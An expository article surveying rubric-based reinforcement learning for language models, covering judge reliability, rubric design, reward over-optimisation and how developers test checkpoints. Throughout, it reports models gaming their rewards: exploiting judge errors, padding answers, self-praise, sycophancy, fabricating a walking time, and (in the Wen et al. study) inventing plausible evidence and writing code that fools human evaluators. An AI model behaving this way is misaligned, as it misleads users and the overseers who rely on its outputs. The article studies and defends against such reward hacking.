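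Training on expert rubrics produced large gains from little data. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 of their prompts, and the share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen model almost 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. The smaller model also improved on two benchmarks by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. Although the training prompts were all single requests, the model improved most at remembering instructions over several turns of conversation, where its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

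Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data. They trained the model only once and did not compare it with one trained on machine-written rubrics or overall preferences. Their results show that expert rubrics can improve a model, but not that they are worth their cost compared with the alternatives.

Rubrics suit instruction-following particularly well. If someone asks for a 200-word letter that mentions three dates and avoids jargon, the request already contains most of the rubric's criteria. For a medical question, the rubric's author has to decide instead what a good answer should include and leave out.

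### Judging errors that average out

Scoring each criterion separately may also make the reward less noisy. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the total reward is

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}=\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},$$

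where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. With equal weights, it is simply the number of criteria. The four boric acid weights give $M_{\text{eff}}=2.9^2/2.39=3.5$, slightly below four because one criterion counts for little. If the typical error on each criterion is 0.3, the typical error in the reward is $0.3/\sqrt{3.5}=0.16$. Ten equally weighted criteria would reduce it to 0.09.

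Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that errors don't average out in this way when they are correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria reduce the typical error only from 0.3 to 0.22, and a hundred reduce it to 0.21. Such correlations are likely when a judge marks the whole rubric in one reply, as theirs did, because its general impression of the answer can affect every mark. Training also makes the errors less random, since the policy learns to write answers that the judge wrongly rewards.

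Their own experiment shows how much gains can differ between tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from scientific documents, using a judge that could see the source passage, which the model could not. On new questions of the same kind, the model's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, as graded by the judge that had supplied the training reward. On outside tests, its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 52.9% in mathematics and from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA, where guessing scores about 25%. These smaller gains are better evidence of improvement because they don't depend on the training judge, but they come from a single run.

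### How many criteria to include

Longer rubrics would always be better if errors were independent and every criterion were useful. Mei and colleagues tested the effect of rubric length by training copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics of four sizes, with equal weight on every criterion. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench require answering research questions with a search tool, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests.

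| Criteria per rubric | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 74.0 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 55.5 | 71.3 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 73.3 |

Training with the largest rubrics gave the model a slightly higher score on research questions than training with the smallest (71.9 against 70.2 on ResearchQA), but a lower score on GPQA (54.0 against 57.0), possibly because long lists encourage broad coverage and short ones encourage getting the main point right. Mei and colleagues describe the search scores as rising steadily with rubric size, but rubrics with 15 to 25 criteria left the model well below its starting score on ResearchQA. GPQA scores fell, rose and fell again as rubric size increased.

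Some of these differences may be noise. When Mei and colleagues tested another version of their model on samples of 100, 400 and 800 questions, it scored 51.0, 54.3 and 52.7 on GPQA. A three-point difference between two rubric sizes is therefore weak evidence.

Cutting a rubric to its essential criteria can also lower a model's performance. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with full rubrics. No single number of criteria appears to work best for every task, so developers have to try several sizes and measure the results on tests that don't use the rubric.

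### When the judge credits too much

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways rubric training can fail. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may be incomplete even if the judge applies it correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with machine-written rubrics. In each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge on 92% of both.

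Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)}J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}.$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the criterion as unmet. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members mark the one with a weight of 3 as unmet, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

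| Training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Only part of this comes from the policy learning to fool the judge. A judge whose verdicts on an unmet criterion vary will sometimes credit it by chance, which helps explain why the rates were already high at the first check. The rate can also rise as the policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, because mistakes then make up more of the new credit. But the measure is conservative, since the whole panel must reject a criterion, and other results show that training with the weak judge went wrong. With that judge, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277 by update 450 even though the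 training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 by update 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the weak judge. The exploitation rate still rose by about 25 percentage points in both.

They also classified more than 53,000 criteria that the judge had wrongly credited. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by explaining two items instead of the required three. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, such as a recommendation without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions. Calibrating each criterion, as Mehta and colleagues'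 experts did, could catch some of these errors before training.

### A cheaper warning sign

Asking three leading models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compare how likely the same policy is to write each answer without the rubric and with it:

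$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer scores −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, its gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to answer as though it could see the rubric. Self-distillation compares the same two kinds of probabilities to train a model, but here they only measure its progress.

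Over each run, the gap closely followed the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked only at or near the end, so a developer who relied on it would have trained for too long.

The measure works because the policy was already good at following a rubric it could see. Before any training, it earned a panel score of 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric in its prompt. Without the rubric in its prompt, the policy trained with the weak judge scored no higher than 0.38 at any check. But an answer that follows the rubric closely can still be poor. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel judged the final medical model worse overall.

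### When the rubric leaves out too much

That opinion came from the earlier comparison, in which the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it couldn't. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
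| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three panel members rated the trained model lower overall. Replacing the weak judge with a strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss suggests that the rubrics were also part of the problem.

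The same thing happened to a lesser extent on HealthBench. The trained model's score against the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but when the panel judged its answers without those rubrics, it rated them 0.24 points lower overall. This weakens the evidence from Gunjal and colleagues, whose main test was also HealthBench. A model that scores higher there meets more of the physicians' criteria, but people might still prefer its old answers.

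The evidence against the trained model also has limits. The evaluators were a panel of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training only once for each setting. Panel members agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but nobody compared the panel's overall preferences with those of people. The panel also had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they made the panel more likely to prefer the original model.

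Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the problem by rewarding what an answer contained much more than what it avoided. They classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list ten facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the false or irrelevant statements that don't.

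The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When it met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false did not rise as it met more presence criteria, so the extra errors may have come from making more claims.

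These results are only correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers with earlier and later answers to the same prompt, which rules out differences in difficulty between prompts as an explanation. But anything else that changed steadily during training would produce the same pattern. For instance, if the judge gave long answers higher scores, the policy would write longer answers, which would meet more presence criteria and contain more mistakes, whatever the balance of the rubric.

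Gunjal and colleagues came closer to testing the cause when they removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics and retrained the model. It scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. This may mean that penalties matter less than Mahmoud and colleagues believe. It could also mean that the machine-written pitfalls were poor, as Gunjal and colleagues suspect, or that HealthBench couldn't detect the difference, since 76% of its weight is on criteria that reward including something. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on rubrics that differ only in how heavily they penalise mistakes and padding, then have people compare the answers without seeing either rubric.

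## Testing whether the model improved

Most developers have one trained model and need to know whether it is better than the one they started with. They can't tell from the training reward, because the reward rises both when the model improves and when the model learns to exploit it. They need other measures, taken at several points in training.

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer travel questions like the one about the 9:40 train. A judge scores each answer against a rubric that covers the arrival time, the walk, the conclusion about the meeting and the steps shown. Every 100 updates, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tests it on questions not used in training. All the numbers are invented.

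| Measure | Start | 100 updates | 200 updates | 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's rubric score | 50 | 62 | 71 | 78 |
| Independent judge's rubric score | 49 | 59 | 63 | 62 |
| People prefer it to the original | – | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Correct verdict on the meeting | 60% | 68% | 69% | 64% |
| Asks for a missing detail | 80% | 79% | 71% | 52% |
| Average length in words | 60 | 66 | 95 | 150 |

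By the training judge's score, the last checkpoint is the best. Every other measure of quality favours an earlier one.

### Rescoring with an independent judge

The easiest check is to have a second judge score the same answers against the same rubric. This judge should come from a different model family, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. The developer should compare how much each judge's scores rose, not the scores themselves, since one judge may be stricter.

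In the travel case, the training judge's score rose by 12 points, then 9, then 7. The independent judge's rose by 10, then 4, then fell by 1. Some shortfall is normal. If a judge's score is true quality $Q$ plus an independent random error $E$, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

points of real quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the errors have a fifth of the variance of quality, that is 0.83 of a point, which matches the first 100 updates. But random error alone would keep this share constant. Here it drops to 0.44 and then below zero, so the policy has probably found answers that the training judge overrates.

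This check can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because both judges use the same criteria. It also can't reveal a mistake that both judges make. Mahmoud and colleagues apply the same comparison to single criteria to calculate their exploitation rate, and they caution that even their panel of three leading models is not ground truth. People should therefore check a sample of the verdicts, including some where the judges agree.

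### Comparing answers blind

Next, people compare the new model's answers with the original's. They see each pair in random order, without the rubric and without knowing which model wrote which answer. Ideally they are not the people who supplied the training feedback.

With 400 comparisons, leaving out ties, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The preference for the first checkpoint (58%) is therefore clear, and the preference for the second (55%) is borderline. People preferred the original model to the last checkpoint, even though the independent judge scored the last checkpoint's answers 13 points higher on the rubric. The rubric therefore probably leaves out something people care about.

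Answer length needs a separate check. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite work that traced a large part of the gains from standard RLHF to longer answers. A simple control is to look separately at pairs of answers of similar length.

| Checkpoint | Similar length: new answer wins | New answer longer: new answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 updates | 145 of 250 (58%) | 87 of 150 (58%) |
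| 200 updates | 47 of 100 (47%) | 173 of 300 (58%) |

After 100 updates, people preferred the new answers by the same margin whatever their length, but after 200 they preferred the new answers only when those were longer. With so few pairs, this difference could still be chance. The extra words may be padding or may contain something useful, and someone who knows the subject has to read them to tell which.

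### Checking against the truth

People may also prefer an answer because it is convincing. If $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, and people approve a share $h$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{approval}=c\,h+(1-c)\,f.$$

The original travel model is right 60% of the time. If people approve 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, overall approval is 60%. A model that is equally accurate but more persuasive might get 50% of its wrong answers approved, raising overall approval to 68%. Only checking its answers against the timetable would show that accuracy had not improved.

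Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences and the other on judgements of this task. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had found in a pilot that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

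The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had written each output.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
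| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the originals', so they hadn't become careless. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed simple tests. One evaluator wrote four tests for a faulty program and was certain it was correct after it passed them all, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

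Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less, so the flawed rewards at least partly caused the other models' worse results.

Researchers dispute how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so the policy could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

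They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer policy that reasoned before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer policy learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. However, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that experiment's result.

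In a reply published there, Wen's team argued that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. Both points are fair, but the original paper didn't mention either restriction and presented its setup as standard practice. The question-answering results are best read as showing what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts. The programming result is stronger evidence, although its reward came from tests rather than people.

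Neither side disputes that the evaluators approved more outputs while correctness stayed almost the same. Human preference therefore can't settle whether a model improved when people lack the time or knowledge to check its outputs. Hosking's annotators had the same difficulty and overlooked errors in assertive answers. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each output was correct, so they leave open whether evaluators who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to fool.

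### Measuring what the feedback never named

Some of the travel questions leave out a detail that the answer needs, such as the length of the walk. The original model asked for the missing detail 80% of the time, and the last checkpoint only 52%. When the last checkpoint didn't ask, it made up a walking time, because the rubric gave points for an arrival time and none for a question.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that sparse feedback can also shift the target. A thumbs-up doesn't specify any quality, so the problem didn't come from too narrow a list of qualities. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and it believes that the new signal from users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's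 main reward by 0.3 and raises its ratings reward by 0.5. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.14 if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but raises it by 0.02 if they are 0.6 and 0.4.

This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

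The testing failed for several reasons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI found the problem only after combining them. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the same thing as the new reward. Some expert testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over qualitative warnings, such as its testers' doubts about this update, even when the numbers look good.

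Developers can't measure every unnamed quality, but they can look for changes by reading early and late answers to the same prompts side by side. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. Few people would think to count apologies beforehand, but anyone who read twenty of the later answers would probably notice them. Once someone notices such a change, the developer can measure it on all the answers.

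### Repeating the tests during training

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

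They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

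For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, choosing the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75, the best of 150 gains 1, and the best of 22,000 gains 0.75 again. The proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising as $n$ increases.

The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

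Because the gold standard is simulated, these curves measure how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Wen's evaluators showed this second gap when they approved wrong answers. The gold and proxy models were also built alike, so they may have shared mistakes, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

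Later experiments found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models directly on preferences to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. When they let a model move far from its starting point, quality peaked after about a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline. For most of the methods, a model's accuracy at ranking the preferred answers had little relation to the quality of its summaries, so training statistics could not have replaced GPT-4's comparison.

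The amount of feedback also affects how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 40%.

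In their experiments, the best gain a proxy could achieve grew with $M$ much as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and left tests with human preferences to future work.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can also delay the decline, though Wang and colleagues report in their survey that each round helps less than the last. None of this work gives developers a safe number of updates, because the point where the decline begins depends on the reward model, the data and the method.

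Developers therefore have to find the peak by testing checkpoints. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares checkpoints with one another, without a gold model, and converts the win rates into Elo ratings like those used in chess. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers every 20 updates with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, which reveals late declines that a single test at the end would miss.

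Choosing the best of many checkpoints is a form of optimisation. If the developer tests thirty checkpoints on the same questions, some of the top scorer's lead will be due to luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a separate set of questions, used only once, gives a fairer estimate of how good it is.

### Reading the results together

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only the training judge's score rises | The policy is exploiting that judge's mistakes |
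| Both judges' scores rise, but people who can't see the rubric prefer the original | The rubric leaves out or undervalues something people care about |
| People prefer the new answers, but no more of them are correct | The answers have become more convincing or more pleasant |
| People prefer the new answers only when they are longer | The model has added useful detail or padding, and an expert must read it to tell which |
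| The named qualities rise and an unnamed one falls | The model has traded one quality for another, which may suit some users |
| All measures of quality rise, then only the training score does | The model improved and then over-optimised, so an earlier checkpoint is better |
| Both judges' scores, blind preference and correctness rise, at similar lengths too, and unnamed qualities hold steady | The model improved |

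The travel model had improved after 100 updates. After 200, it met more of the rubric's criteria, but it was hardly more accurate and asked for missing details less often. By 300, its accuracy, the independent judge's score and people's preference for its answers had all fallen. The developer should keep the first checkpoint, or repeat the run and save more checkpoints between 100 and 200 updates.

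### Planting a known fault

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, which makes it hard to tell whether such checks catch it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the fault themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric and another looks for an irrelevant feature. The policy's reward is

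$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The feature was a particular word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a set format. Training used only the total, but the researchers could follow both parts.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and on medical questions, with one planted feature per run. They dated the start of exploitation to the first update at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the total and the clean reward, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

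Exploitation began in six of the eight runs, between update 68 and update 478. It began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Blessings were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and the policy was exploiting them by update 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers on both tasks, and the policy took more than 450 updates to start exploiting it. A short test run can therefore miss a fault that a longer one would expose. The other two runs never showed exploitation, perhaps because the feature was too rare for the policy to find.

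The planted faults also show that the results depend heavily on which outside test is used. The table gives scores for the models trained on instruction-following. IFBench tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers to general requests.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 |
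| Bonus for a particular word | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the model that praised its own answers, although it had become much worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge on Arena-Hard shares some of the planted preferences. An outside test is useful only if it doesn't reward the same shortcut as the training judge.

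CHERRL makes the problem easier than it usually is, because each run had one simple planted fault, while a real judge has many subtle ones. The "clean" score also came from a language model, so it can only approximate quality.

Even so, the runs allow a fair test of methods for detecting exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that read the training logs, including the total reward but not the clean reward, and compared early answers with late ones. It dated the start of exploitation to within 16 updates in five of the six runs and was 82 updates late in the other. Simpler monitors that examined each update separately missed the exploitation entirely in three runs, because an answer that praises itself or ends with a blessing may look harmless until someone sees that almost every answer now does the same.

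## Changing the training when only the scores rise

The travel model's last checkpoint was trained for too long, with an incomplete rubric and a judge that rated answers too generously. Each fault needs its own remedy, because a better judge would not have made the model ask about the walk, and the judge would still have overrated answers if the rubric had included another criterion.

| What the tests show | Likely fault | Change to try |
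|---|---|---|
| An independent judge rejects much of the new credit | The judge misapplies the criteria | Use a better judge, or let a program check exact answers |
| Judges agree on the criteria, but readers object to something the rubric never mentions | The criteria omit it | Repair the rubric before or during training |
| Readers object to a serious failure that the rubric does mention | Minor points make up for it | Gate or group the criteria |
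| Quality rose, then fell | Training ran too long | Use an earlier checkpoint, or vary the criteria |

### When the judge misapplies the criteria

A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate judges mark answers to 1,000 medical prompts and compared the marks with their panel's majority verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, which became their strong judge, wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrongly credited 5.0%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1%. The answers came from an untrained model, so the comparison can rule out a bad judge but can't show how accurate a good one will remain during training.

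For criteria with exact answers, a program can make the final decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model that answers questions about images. A language model that isn't shown the correct answer copies out the answer given in the response of the model being trained, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. One question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. A response described the boiler at length but never named it. An ordinary judge gave it full credit, but the copying model found no answer to copy, so the program gave it zero.

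Yu and colleagues then tested their judge on deliberately bad responses. On responses designed to deceive it, the judge gave undeserved credit on 21.2% of the criteria without the program and 18.0% with it. On responses that never reached a final answer, the figures were 15.1% and 11.5%. The judge was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses either way, so a routine accuracy test would not have shown the difference. The experiment did not measure whether the policy improved.

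### When the criteria omit something

Developers can look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. A judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. The cycle repeats up to seven times. The rubric for one question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the location.

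Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of benchmark answers in which the better one was already labeled. Scoring with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The figure was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66), so most of the gain must have come from better criteria rather than more of them.

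Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics from several methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on outside benchmarks. In a test that corrects for answer length, one model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 18.2% with directly written rubrics and 22.8% with the best alternative. However, GPT-4.1 was the judge, and no people compared the answers. The researchers did not track the gap between the training reward and an independent score, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

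Some faults appear only as the policy changes, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. At each update, a language model compares the current policy's answers with those of either the original model or a slightly earlier version of the policy, and turns the differences into about eight new criteria per prompt. For example, one rubric on testing for carbon dioxide rewarded any answer that mentioned limewater turning milky, so an answer that explained why this test identifies carbon dioxide scored the same as one that added an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that distinguishes them.

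This method improved results on held-out tests by up to 8% over training on the original human-written rubrics alone. The tests included general benchmarks, science questions with known answers, and a fixed set of rubrics without any of the new criteria. Language models judged the responses on every test except the science questions.

Rezaei and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why new criteria can repair one omission and leave others. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of many criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The training update under the rubric then differs from the update under the true reward by at most

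$$C\sum_{k\ \text{unlisted}}|w_k|,$$

where $C$ depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Suppose the travel rubric omits asking for missing details (weight 5), avoiding padding (3) and warning about delays (2). Adding the first lowers the sum from 10 to 5. The limit on the error halves, but padding still costs nothing, and the policy may start asking questions when no detail is missing.

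The formula sets only an upper limit, so the actual error may not halve. The proof also assumes that new criteria are valid, correctly weighted and correctly judged. Comparing two answers can reveal only their differences, so if the policy and its control both invent a walking time, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion against it. Repairs before training also cover only the faults that the attacking model finds.

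New criteria can also penalise known exploits. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a research system, DR Tulu, that writes a rule penalising each new exploit it detects during training. This suits rubrics that mostly reward responses for what they include, but the model being trained has already learned the exploit by the time the rule is added.

### When minor points outweigh a serious failure

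A complete rubric can still rank answers badly if easy points make up for a failure that matters. Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional ones and calculate

$$r_{\text{gated}}=m\,\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where the scores $s_k$ and weights $w_k$ are as before. (The division by total weight makes the scores easier to compare here.) The gate $m$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise it is 1.

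Suppose the only essential criterion in the rubric for the train example is whether the answer correctly states if the person will be on time for the meeting. One answer reads, "9:40 plus 2 hours 35 minutes is 12:15. The 20-minute walk makes it 12:25, so you will be on time." Another reads, "You will be late. Take an earlier train."

| Criterion | Weight | "You will be on time" | "You will be late" |
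|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 12:15 as the arrival time | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds the walk | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches the right verdict (essential) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the working | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Plain weighted sum** | | **10/15 = 0.67** | **5/15 = 0.33** |
| **Gated score** | | **0** | **0.33** |

The answer that makes the traveller late scores higher than the other answer under the plain sum, but lower under the gate. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, the gate would change the first answer's advantage from +1 to −1 and the other's from −1 to +1.

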